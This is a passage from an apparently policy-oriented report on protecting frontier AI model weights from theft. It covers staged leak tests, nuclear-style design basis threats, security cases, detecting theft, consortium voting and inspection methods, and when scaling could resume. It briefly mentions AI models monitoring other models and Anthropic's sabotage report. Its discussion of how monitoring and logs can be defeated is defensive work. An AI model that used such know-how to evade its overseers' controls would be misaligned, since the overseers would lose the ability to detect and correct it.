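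A developer can also test its monitoring by staging harmless leaks. Security staff send dummy data out by different routes, without telling the people who watch the alarms, and count how many of the leaks those people catch. If they catch 20 out of 20, the detection rate for leaks of that kind is at least 86 percent at 95 percent confidence. The calculation is the same as for failed attacks, but a dummy leak costs far less than a red team, so a developer can stage hundreds. The usefulness of an egress limit depends on the daily chance of noticing a theft, which these tests would measure.

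Measurements cover only what someone thought to measure. An intruder who controls the monitoring equipment can also make everything look normal, so the records should be kept on machines that the administrators of the weight servers cannot alter. A company may choose dummy leaks that it knows it can catch, so an outside team should design them.

### Intelligence about attackers

Intelligence services can sometimes see which tools a foreign state has, which companies it is targeting and whether it already has a stolen model. A company cannot learn these things by testing its own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that government red teams will produce better assessments than commercial ones, because government teams can imitate methods that real attackers are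 using.

Reports from intelligence services are the most direct evidence about state attackers, but they have large gaps. A service may miss an operation, or detect it and keep quiet to protect a source or because it uses the same software flaw itself. A government also has a reason to exaggerate the threat if it wants a bigger security budget, or to play it down if it wants a model released quickly. Members of a consortium who cannot see the underlying reports have to take the government's word for what they show.

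### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators define the strongest attack that a power plant must be able to repel, called the design basis threat, and judge the plant against it rather than trying to prove it secure against everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened this threat in 2007. Plants now have to expect several teams attacking from several directions. A 2005 law requires a staged assault at least once every three years.

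The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains how the assaults work. Inspectors first play through attacks on a model of the plant to find its weak points. On a second visit, a mock attack force tries to reach the safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core. A second group of guards defends the plant with simulated weapons, while the normal guards keep protecting it against real attackers. Members of the US special operations forces help plan the attacks and assess both sides.

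In the past, nuclear plants often had their own security officers play the attackers, and the results were inconsistent. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the attackers now train to a common standard and are separate from the guards. Plants still receive advance notice, for safety reasons. The NRC expects the exercises to prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to the design basis threat, but makes no claim about worse attacks.

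Pressure can influence how the attacker is defined. In 2006 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the NRC's process for revising the definition generally logical, but could not clearly trace some of the changes to an analysis of the terrorist threat.

The tests can also become weaker. In April 2026 the NRC decided that by 2028 it will observe the staged assaults instead of leading them, and plant owners will take over that role (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). NRC staff had proposed cutting the inspection time from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*). The NRC will also inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two.

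The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* argues that 25 years of experience allow the agency to concentrate on the most important issues with about half the resources. In June the agency also proposed looser security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that those rules would save owners money and leave plants more exposed. A consortium that copies the nuclear model should decide in advance who leads the tests and make that decision hard to change.

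Testing against a defined attacker would work well for model weights. Thiergart and colleagues already use one for SL5, based on RAND's OC5. Developers could also keep attackers and defenders separate, test on a fixed schedule and regularly revise the definition of the threat.

Staged assaults are harder to adapt to AI companies. A few dozen trained people can imitate a terrorist squad fairly well, but not an intelligence service that has spent decades placing agents and intercepting messages. A theft of weights can also be silent and last for months, unlike an assault on a reactor, which is loud and short. A test of a plant may stay valid for years because the plant changes slowly, but an AI company may change its software every day. Guards who stop the attackers at the last door have clearly won, but a developer that catches one intruder cannot be sure that another has not already left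 with a copy.

### Writing a security case

A security case combines the different kinds of evidence in one argument that other people can challenge. It draws on the safety cases that engineers write for high-risk systems. Brundage and colleagues call for research into a version that would cover a whole AI company. Anthropic's sabotage report already has some features of a security case. It sets out its main claims, gives a date after which the authors largely stopped considering new evidence, and names the models its conclusion covers. The company did not think the risks were understood well enough to agree on a precise probability.

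The example below uses invented numbers. A developer keeps a model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights in one isolated building and wants to show that the hazard from OC4 attackers stays within 2 percent a year, or about 3 percent over 18 months.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the named attacker copies the weights during the period is at most 3% |
| Attacker | One OC4 operation: 100 experienced people, one year, up to $10 million, including any employees or suppliers' staff they recruit |
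| Period | 1 January 2027 to 30 June 2028 |
| Argument | The weights can leave through the network, on a device, or from another copy. The network is too slow, guards stop devices, and no unprotected copies exist |
| Evidence | Outside engineers measured the network limit at 15 megabytes a day. Testers tried 30 times to carry out a marked drive, and guards stopped them every time. Auditors searched for other copies |
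| Known gaps | Nobody tested for a backdoor in the chips. The testers could not threaten anyone's family. The estimate of how often attackers will try is a judgement |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2028, or earlier if the developer moves the weights, raises the limit or finds an intruder, or if someone breaks the encryption |

If a thief compresses the weights a hundredfold, the thief still has to send out 10 gigabytes. At 15 megabytes a day, that takes 667 days, or about 22 months, even if the thief uses all the traffic. The network limit therefore protects the weights for the whole period even if nobody notices the attempted theft, as long as the limit works. The developer estimates a 0.3 percent chance that the limit fails and a thief exploits the failure.

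After thirty failed attempts with a drive, the success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. The developer estimates a 20 percent chance that the attacker makes one such attempt during the period, which contributes 1.9 percent. It allows another 0.5 percent for a forgotten copy. The total is 2.7 percent, just under the limit.

A critic should question the estimated chance of an attempt. If it is 40 percent instead of 20, the total rises to 4.6 percent and the claim fails. More tests with drives would help, since 59 failures instead of 30 would bring the total to 2.8 percent even at the higher estimate. The untested chips are a more serious problem, because the total doesn't include any risk from them. A reviewer should ask the developer to add a figure for this attack or state openly that the claim excludes it.

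The developer writes the case that its protection is good enough and wants that case to succeed, so someone else should look for flaws in it. The developer can also hide a weakness in the case's definitions, for example by leaving suppliers' staff out of the definition of the attacker. Even if the case is honest, members of a consortium may reach different verdicts because they weigh the same evidence differently.

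A case needs an expiry date because encryption that is secure now may be broken later. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses their models had found in some encryption methods posed no immediate threat to the public. But they also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, ABC News reported. The NSA has revealed that adversaries of the United States are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A thief who intercepts encrypted weights in transit between two sites today may be able to read them before they are obsolete. The case has to cover such files for as long as the model is worth stealing, because changing the encryption afterwards does not protect a file that the thief already has.

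### Would anyone notice a theft?

Suppose a developer's weights had a 20 percent chance of being stolen during the past year, and the developer noticed no theft. If it would notice one theft in ten, the chance that a theft happened is still about 18 percent. If it would notice half, the chance is 11 percent, and if it would notice nine in ten, just over 2 percent.

The usual starting point is logs, which can show who opened the weight files, which programs ran and how much data left. An intruder with enough control will delete or change them, so the developer should immediately send a copy to a separate system where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. The developer should also keep the logs for years, because investigators may not know what to look for until a stolen model appears. An egress limit helps because a slower theft gives the developer more chances to notice it in the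 logs.

Decoy files give a clearer signal. A developer can store a file that looks like the weights of a valuable model but that nobody needs for work. Anyone who opens it has either made a mistake or is looking for something to steal, so alarms are rare and worth investigating. If the decoy contains a real but weak model with distinctive outputs, the developer may also recognise it if it turns up elsewhere. Decoys work best against outsiders who are still exploring the network, since insiders who use the real files every day will not open a decoy.

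Developers may also be able to recognize a stolen model by its response to a secret phrase or by a forensic watermark in its weights. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. A developer could use the same method to compare a suspicious service with its own model. A match would not prove theft by itself, because distillation can also make two models behave alike.

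None of these traces helps if a state keeps the model to itself, so the developer has to rely on its logs and on intelligence. A red team can test the logs. After the team succeeds in a staged theft, the developer can ask its investigators to work out what was taken and when, without telling them the answer. If they can't, they probably couldn't reconstruct a real theft either.

### Publishing the evidence without helping attackers

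A report that convinces outsiders the protection works may also help a thief find its weakest point. By law, the NRC keeps the details of its staged assaults secret, and Anthropic redacted the caveats about its own controls. But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and readers cannot tell whether a company withheld details for that reason or for security.

A developer can publish much of the useful evidence without giving a thief much help. It can publish the attacker it plans for, the period covered, who did the testing, how many attacks they made, how many succeeded and how long the repairs took. It can withhold the attack routes, the names of custodians and any unrepaired flaws. The egress limit is a borderline case. Publishing it would let a thief calculate how long a theft would take, but would also let everyone judging the protection make the same calculation. A low enough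 limit works even if the thief knows it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises or divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Without these precautions, an auditor who works for several developers might collect a list of all their weaknesses, which would itself be worth stealing.

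Developers also need to learn from one another's failures. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a dedicated organisation through which they could share reports of incidents and near misses, with sensitive details removed. The organisation would itself need strong protection. A developer that discovers a flaw in widely used hardware has to warn other developers before it tells the public, but each company it tells makes a leak more likely. Setting a firm publication date when the first warning goes out gives everyone time to fix the flaw and prevents the developer from keeping it secret indefinitely.

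## How a consortium could agree that protection is adequate

A consortium needs a way to turn its members' separate verdicts on a security case into one decision. The difficulty depends on how many members hold the weights and how much they can safely show one another.

### The Consortium in Plan A

The most detailed published design for such a body is the Consortium in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The scenario describes, year by year, how governments could delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. It is intended as a recommendation, not a prediction.

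Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario it summarises, describes an agreement that starts with the United States and China. Other countries join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The two main powers control the supply of new AI chips and track down about 98.5 percent of the existing ones. The chips go into licensed data centres called whitesites, which each side's auditors may inspect. Companies still train the models, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. Each government regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator.

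Almost all the research is public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, explains that this means anyone can see what an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code, and can run any experiment they can run. Nobody, including the researchers, can read the weights directly.

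The scenario advises against publishing weights, partly because a covert project could use the model to speed up its own research. It could do the same with stolen weights. By the scenario's calculations, a project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors never find would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With stolen weights, it could start from the leading model and continue with the published methods, so the plan's timetable depends on preventing theft.

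To prevent theft, the whitesites limit bandwidth so tightly that sending out the weights would take decades. Guards search people for drives. AI models from other companies and countries monitor the models inside, and people and AI systems constantly attack the sites to test their security.

The bandwidth limit is hard to combine with public access. If thieves can compress 1,000 gigabytes of weights a hundredfold, they must be held to 1.4 megabytes a day for the theft to take 20 years. Even if checks on the model's answers confine them to 0.1 percent of the traffic, the site can send out only 1.4 gigabytes a day, or about 460,000 pages of text, while Plan A promises the models to everyone in the world. Larger models would allow more traffic, but a service on that scale would still need much stronger checks, or separate sites with weaker models. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement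 objected more generally that total transparency is to some extent the opposite of hardening a system against hackers.

The plan has less detail on how to settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. In general, the Consortium bans whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

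*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the scenario, objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of case-by-case bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. The reviewer doubts that the two powers would make their economies so vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of the scenario's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining with full transparency would still be much better than the current situation, and invited the reviewer to propose something better.

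For weight security, the reviewer has the stronger argument. Scientists everywhere could examine the Chinese company's learning technique and advise their governments, but they could not do the same for a whitesite's defences, because publishing those would help thieves. So members would have to bargain over evidence that most of them had never seen.

### One project, several projects or an industry body

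Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries would ban advanced AI training outside the project. A companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, lists easier protection of the weights as one advantage of the project.

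Votes in this project depend on investment, and the United States gets 52 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block those, but to pass one it would need at least five of the other eight founders. If a finding that protection is adequate doesn't count as a major decision, the United States could make it without the other members' agreement.

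In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a project under the direct control of the US government. A single government would then both control the weights and judge whether they were secure. It could reach a decision easily, but anyone else would find that decision hard to trust. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a partnership of middle powers, modelled partly on Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN, so that its members need not depend on the United States or China. Such a partnership would add another holder of advanced weights.

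Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But the Forum has no inspectors and can't order a member to stop training.

| Institution | Who holds the most advanced weights | Who judges their security |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's Consortium | Companies in several countries | National regulators, then governments by bargaining |
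| Forethought's project | One project with sites in several countries | Members, by weighted vote |
| US government project | One government | The same government |
| Partnership of middle powers | The partnership, alongside American and Chinese developers | The partners |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each company | Each company for itself |

### Allies and rivals

Allies who fear an outside thief all want to find the weaknesses before the thief does. They can exchange red-team reports, lend one another testers and let a partner's engineers walk through their data centres. The main risks are that an ally carelessly leaks a report or, out of politeness, hesitates to call a friendly government's data centre insecure.

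Rivals are in a different position because each is the most capable thief the other has to fear, so a thorough inspection could reveal enough to make adequate protection inadequate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that Chinese theft of an American company's weights was "quite plausible", and that security staff at the companies assumed Chinese spies were probably already inside. A Chinese inspector who learned where the cameras are, which alarms the guards ignore and who can copy the weights could pass this to Chinese intelligence. An American inspector in China could do the same for American intelligence.

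Each rival also wants the others to keep out terrorists, criminals and covert projects, but would like to be able to get in itself. So even good advice from a rival on how to improve a site's security deserves suspicion.

Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, as the Allied staffs were, without fully trusting one another. He notes that the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, at the time. The spying succeeded, so the comparison gives reason to hope that rivals can cooperate, but not that they can keep secrets from each other.

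Under Plan A, new American data centres would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could undo the other's progress if the deal collapsed, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But a rival's army that can easily reach a data centre can also try to capture it. The operators would therefore need a way to erase the weights within minutes, and inspectors would have to check that it works without learning how to disable it.

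Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that any slowdown will need a way to share information about AI development and tools to check that the information is true. It draws a parallel with nuclear arms control. Arms control inspectors have long had to confirm facts about secret objects without learning the secrets, and they have two main methods for doing so.

### Managed access

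Under managed access, inspectors may enter a sensitive site, but the host controls what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how this works when one state accuses another of a violation and demands an inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

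Choosing racks at random for inspection would work well in a data centre. Suppose the host claims that all 200 racks in a hall have tamper-proof casings, but 20 of them don't. Inspectors who pick ten racks have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If they pick 30, the chance is 97 percent. They only need to see the outside of the racks, and they learn nothing about the network or the guards' routines.

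The method is weaker against things that are easy to move. Under the convention, the host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. That may be too short to dismantle a chemical plant, but it is long enough to delete an unprotected copy of a model. An inspection for weights would have to start within minutes or rely on inspectors who live at the site. States have also been reluctant to use the procedure. None demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because doing so means making a formal accusation, which is a serious diplomatic step. A consortium could avoid the need for accusations by inspecting every holder on a random schedule.

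### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only the answer to a question agreed beforehand. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed one for checking nuclear warheads. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer compares it with an agreed threshold for plutonium, and a green or red light comes on. The inspector never sees the measurements, which could reveal the design of the weapon.

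A similar device on a data centre's outgoing cable could show green as long as traffic stays below the agreed limit, without revealing when traffic peaks or who receives it. Another could check the attestation reports of all the chips and show green only if every chip runs approved software. Inspectors would learn that the software matches a version both sides have examined, but not how many chips of each kind the host owns.

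The host worries that the device secretly records or transmits data, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. The two sides can build the device together from simple parts and make, say, 20 identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes several others home to dismantle. If the host had tampered with five of the 20, an inspector who took ten home would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one of them. But the inspector can't take home the device that has been near the secret, so nobody fully checks it after use. The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026 are another reason for caution, because the attackers forged attestation reports from chips that looked genuine.

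Above all, an information barrier can check only what its designers thought to check. METR met a similar problem when it assessed the risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when more people saw it, they raised many considerations that the group had missed. Planned Obsolescence cites a friend of its author who compared this to auditing a building's security by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

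Rivals need red-team tests as well as confirmation that a site has passed its checks, but neither can let the other's hackers learn the routes into its sites. They could use a team from countries that both accept, and keep the team at the site until the host has repaired whatever it found. The other side would learn how many attacks the team made, how many succeeded and whether the repairs passed a second test. This still depends on neither government having recruited a member of the team.

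### Ten holders

Even if each site passes inspection, the consortium as a whole may not be safe enough. Suppose ten members each hold an equally capable model and each faces a theft hazard of 5 percent a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one member is robbed within a year is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent.

A thief needs only one of the ten models, so the consortium has to set a limit for all holders together and work out what it allows each of them:

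| Holders | At least one theft in a year, at 5% each | The same over two years | Hazard allowed per holder for a joint limit of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 23% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% | 0.2% |

Nobody can test for a hazard as low as 0.2 percent. Each of the ten holders would have to withstand about 6,000 test attacks, according to the red-team calculation used earlier and assuming four real attempts a year.

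Assuming that thefts are independent can overstate or understate the risk. If all ten holders use the same chips and one flaw exposes all of them, the thefts tend to happen together. The chance of at least one theft is then lower than 40 percent, but the chance of losing everything is higher. A state may also have the staff for only one top-priority operation a year. It will choose the easiest target, so the joint hazard then depends mostly on the worst-protected holder. If such an operation would succeed 5 percent of the time against each of nine holders and 30 percent of the time against the tenth, the hazard from it is close to 30 percent, however well protected the other nine are.

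The consortium should therefore judge a new holder by how much it would raise the joint hazard. Nine holders at 0.2 percent each have a joint hazard of 1.8 percent. Adding a tenth at 3 percent would raise it to 4.7 percent, even though 3 percent might look acceptable for a single site. The consortium could reject the applicant, help it improve, or offer it membership without a copy of the weights. Members without copies could still vote, share the income and use the model over a restricted connection.

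Kokotajlo and his colleagues want several companies in several countries to have leading models so that no president or chief executive controls all of them, but every additional holder makes theft more likely. Two or three well-protected sites in different countries might be a reasonable compromise. Consortium members without a site would have to trust the hosts to keep giving them access to the models, and would probably demand a share in the power to switch the sites off. Forethought's design gives the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches.

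Forethought also proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part. Suppose five members hold one part each, any three parts are enough to restore the weights, and each part has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets three or more is then about 0.1 percent. The scheme also stops any one or two members from restoring the weights without the others' knowledge. But it protects only stored copies, so a thief would instead target a data centre that runs the model.

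### Why shared evidence may not bring agreement

Suppose two members have agreed on the attacker and the limit, and must decide whether one site meets that limit. The sceptic puts the chance that the protection is adequate at 20 percent, and the optimist puts it at 80 percent. They commission a red-team test. Both agree that the site has a 95 percent chance of passing if its protection is adequate and a 40 percent chance if it isn't.

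Under Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the protection is adequate by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. The sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 4 and the optimist with odds of 4 to 1.

| Clean tests in a row | Sceptic's confidence | Optimist's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 2 | 59% | 96% |
| 3 | 77% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | Over 99% |

After one clean test, the optimist is ready to sign and the sceptic still thinks the protection is probably inadequate. Both positions are reasonable. If the consortium requires 90 percent confidence from every member, it needs five independent clean tests. A failed test changes confidence much more than a clean one. A single failure would cut the optimist's confidence from 80 to 25 percent, because an adequate site would fail only one time in 20.

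In practice the members will also disagree about how informative the test is. The sceptic may believe that the testers are far weaker than a real intelligence service, and that even an inadequate site would pass 90 percent of the time. Three clean tests would then raise the sceptic's confidence only from 20 to 23 percent, and it would take 67 to reach 90 percent. More tests of the same kind would be a waste of money, so the members need one that the sceptic believes an inadequate site would struggle to pass. If a site has a 90 percent chance of passing when it is adequate and only a 10 percent chance when it isn't, one clean result raises the sceptic's confidence from 20 to 69 percent, which is more than two of the original tests would.

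Two members who are equally confident that the protection is adequate may vote differently. Let L be the harm to a member from accepting inadequate protection, and D the harm from rejecting adequate protection. The member should accept when its confidence is above L / (L + D). A member that considers a theft nine times as bad as a needless delay should want 90 percent confidence, while one that considers it three times as bad should want 75 percent. At 77 percent, the first would refuse and the second would accept. They have to negotiate this difference, because no test can settle it.

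### A procedure for reaching a decision

A consortium can't remove these disagreements, but it can find out what they are about and stop them from lasting forever. One procedure has five steps:

1. Before anyone sees results, the members write down the attacker, the period, the joint hazard limit and the tests. They also agree on what counts as a clean test, so that a member that dislikes a result can't say that the test was never serious.
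2. Each member's experts estimate the hazard separately and submit their figures in sealed form, with reasons. If they discuss the case first, junior members tend to move towards the figure that the most powerful one names. After the estimates are open, everyone may revise them once.
3. A member that still objects has to name a test that would change its mind, and say what result it expects. The consortium pays for the test if it is feasible and costs less than an agreed amount. A member that can't name any possible result that would satisfy it has an objection to the whole project, which belongs in a political negotiation.
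4. The members decide by a rule that they fixed at the start, on a date that they also fixed at the start.
5. The record includes the dissenting estimates and the events that the dissenters predict. If one of those events occurs, the consortium reopens the case.

Step 2 needs a rule for combining the figures. Suppose five members estimate the annual hazard at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 12 percent, and the limit is 2 percent. The site fails if the consortium uses the average, 3.6 percent, but passes if it uses the median (the middle figure), 1.5 percent. The most worried member can't move the median by writing 40 instead of 12. But if that member is the only one who knows about a spy at the site, using the median would discard the best-informed estimate. An outlier should therefore lead to a test under step 3 before the consortium applies any formula.

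The consortium would also have to decide who must be convinced. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by a group of Chinese and Western scientists, asks developers of advanced systems for a quantitative safety case "that would convince the scientific community". This is a good standard for claims about how a model behaves, but scientists would need access to secrets to judge claims about security, so a small panel from several countries would have to stand in for the community.

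### Unanimity, supermajority or inspectorate

Suppose nine members each examine a site independently and each is right 80 percent of the time. The decision rule then makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance of accepting an adequate site | Chance of accepting an inadequate site |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 13% | Almost zero |
| Two-thirds (six of nine) | 91% | 0.3% |
| Simple majority | 98% | 2% |
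| One inspectorate that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |
| One inspectorate that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 5% |

Requiring unanimity almost never lets a bad site through, but it also rejects most of the good ones. It gives every member a veto to trade for concessions on other issues. Members may accept these drawbacks when approving a bad site could be catastrophic and there are only two or three members. Two equal powers have no real alternative, because a majority of two is both of them. The critical review of Plan A doubts that either the United States or China would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

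The two-thirds rule does very well in the table only because nine members examine the protection separately and their mistakes cancel out. If all nine read the same report by the same inspectors, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the vote will be little more reliable than the report. A supermajority is therefore worth having only if several members can afford their own experts and the host lets them in, though each extra team is also a risk when the members are rivals.

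With an independent inspectorate, fewer people need access to secrets, because the inspectors can see the whole site and tell the members only whether it passed. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on halting dangerous AI development, takes this approach to large training runs. The international agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every party enough information to judge for itself. Exceptions for specific activities would need a two-thirds vote of the agency's executive council. The same division of labour would suit weight security, with inspectors establishing the facts and members deciding on exceptions.

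The inspectorate's power to compel changes matters as much as its knowledge. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a US bill under which outside auditors would judge whether a company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks, as well as whether the company follows its own rules. The draft gave no power to force a company to act on the auditors' advice, but an aide to the bill's sponsor said the final version would. If an inspectorate lacks this power, a developer can ignore its advice when following it is expensive. But having the power makes the inspectorate a target for lobbying and for spies, since its files describe the weak points of every site.

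For a consortium of allies, the best combination is probably an inspectorate's report and a two-thirds vote. Rivals are more likely to accept a joint inspectorate in which each side has a veto, with a limit on how long a veto lasts without new evidence.

The rule also has to cover what happens when the members fail to decide. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company that publishes an incomplete account of a new technique. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of a different concern. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. Security could decline in the same way if members tolerate one exception after another. If each approval expires after a fixed period, a slow or distracted consortium ends up with no approval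 instead of an outdated one.

### Reasons to exaggerate or play down the risk

A member's estimate may reflect what it stands to gain. A leading developer wants its own protection to pass, but competitors that are behind have a reason to find it inadequate, because every extra month of tests gives them time to catch up. A state that plans to steal the weights has a reason to call the defences adequate. A member whose weights have already been stolen may also keep quiet, because it would lose its licence to hold them if it admitted the theft.

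Members that take turns being judged can also trade favours by approving each other's sites. The simplest remedy is to exclude the holder from the vote on its own protection and keep the estimates secret until everyone has submitted one. The consortium can also check its members' honesty by having them predict test results and scoring each prediction by its squared error. Suppose one member gives the next red team a 10 percent chance of success and another gives it 50 percent. If the team succeeds, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, and if it fails, they are 0.01 and 0.25. After a few dozen tests, a member that always exaggerates in one direction will have a visibly poor score. This check works less well for risks that no test covers, such as a backdoor from the chip factory, and a clever member would save its exaggerations for those.

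Companies also have to consider competition law, because Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict agreements between competitors. Sharing information about attacks is fairly safe legally. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among rival companies not to train or sell a model until all of them approve its security is much riskier, because it limits what they produce. The companies could ask the authorities for an opinion in advance, but a law or a government order would give them stronger legal protection.

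Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when companies help write the standards for their own industry. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipes that protect electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. Established AI companies could similarly use a security standard to keep out newcomers by requiring buildings that only they can afford. The SL5 Task Force includes decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Their knowledge is indispensable for writing a standard, but people without a stake in the market should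 decide who has met it.

### Who holds the secret intelligence

In a consortium of allies, most of the secret evidence about state attackers would come from the United States. If the consortium included both the United States and China, each government would know more than anyone else about the attack the other fears most, and would have strong reasons not to share what it knows.

Governments have sometimes persuaded others by showing them evidence. In February 1993 the United States let the International Atomic Energy Agency show its board satellite pictures of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board demanded that North Korea let inspectors in. Ten years later, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Much of this came from a single informant whose story was false, and the other council members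 could not question him.

A consortium can ask a member with secret evidence to show it to a few inspectors from other countries, who then report how strong they think it is. If the member refuses, its private assurance that nobody is planning a theft should not count in favour of approval, since nobody else can check it and a mistake could be permanent. A private warning could still justify a delay of, say, 60 days while testers look for the weakness. To stop members from using warnings to hold up a competitor, each could get one such delay a year and would have to produce evidence to get another.

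## Deciding when scaling can resume

A consortium that finds its protection inadequate can stop its members from training more capable models until they have improved it. During the pause, the stakes stop rising because nobody creates more valuable weights, and engineers get time for slow work such as rebuilding data centres, replacing chips and vetting staff. But a thief can still steal the existing weights. If the chance of theft is 20 percent a year, the chance over a nine-month pause is about 15 percent.

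Outsiders keep working during a pause. If the members are 12 months ahead of openly available models and pause for nine, they may have only three months of lead left. A smaller lead makes the weights less worth stealing, but it also leaves the members less time to make their next model safe. A thief who gets the weights during the pause has no reason to comply with it, and could use them to train a successor while the members wait.

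The members can lower the hazard quickly by deleting copies of the weights. In the earlier example of 20 public sites with a 2 percent hazard each, the chance of a theft from at least one site was 33 percent a year. Deleting the copies at 15 of those sites would lower it to just under 10 percent, although customers would probably get slower service.

### Full pause, ceiling or isolated site

A full pause stops all training of leading models, while a capability ceiling lets developers train and release models up to an agreed level. A consortium could also allow more capable models but confine them to one isolated site with few copies.

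Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of today's best model would do 1 unit of harm, the theft of a model at the ceiling 2 units, and the theft of a next-generation model 10. Public models run at the 20 sites from the example above. Multiplying each harm by the chance of theft gives the expected harm:

| Rule | Most capable model | Where it runs | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
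| Full pause | Today's | 20 public sites | 0.33 |
| Capability ceiling | Somewhat better than today's | 20 public sites | 0.66 |
| Isolated site with a 1% hazard | Next generation | Isolated site, with today's model still public | 0.43 |
| Isolated site with a 5% hazard | Next generation | Isolated site, with today's model still public | 0.83 |
| No restriction | Next generation | 20 public sites | 3.3 |

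On these figures, the isolated site is safer than the ceiling only if its own hazard is below about 3.3 percent a year. It therefore depends more than the other options on a number nobody can measure well. It also gives the host country the best model. RAND's 2026 design for such sites covers running finished models, not training them.

A full pause is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is training a large model. A ceiling requires a measure of capability, and developers cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do. But members give up the most under a full pause, so they may abandon it first.

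### From one company's promise to a shared rule

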